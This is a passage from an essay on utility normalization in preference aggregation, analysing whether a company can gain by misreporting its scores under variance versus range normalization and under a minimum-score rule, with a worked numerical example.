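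Lying is riskier for a party with incomplete information. Suppose the company reported V's lowest score, 1, for B, and E then turned out to be unavailable. A, B and C would all have a lowest score of 0, and the tie could go to C, which the company likes least. Armstrong's essay on normalization reports that Owen Cotton-Barratt found variance normalization to be resistant, in a certain sense, to lying by a party that doesn't know the other utilities, though Armstrong says he didn't fully understand the point.

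A simplified model suggests why it might be true when the agent adds up the normalized scores. Let v(x) be the company's true score for option x minus its average score, and let v′(x) be the same for its report. If the company has no idea which options the other candidates favour, its report shifts the chance that the agent picks x roughly in proportion to v′(x). Its expected gain is then proportional to

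Σₓ v(x) · v′(x).

Variance normalization fixes the sum of the squares of v′(x), so the expression is largest when v′ is proportional to v, and the company does best by reporting honestly. Range normalization requires only that the reports lie between 0 and 1, so the expression is largest when the company reports 1 for every option above its average and 0 for every option below it. With A, B and C, it would report 1 for B instead of 0.625. Under range normalization, a party can therefore gain by exaggerating even if it knows nothing about the others.

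This protection doesn't carry over to a minimum. Suppose the company knows only that the standard scores on H are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, in one of six equally likely orders. If it reports V honestly and options are ranked by their minimum standard score, A wins in three of the six cases and B in the other three, for an average true V of 7.5. If it reports 2 instead of 6 for B, A wins in four cases and B in two, for an average true V of 8. Variance normalization limits how far the company can lower B's score, but the company can still lower it enough to gain.
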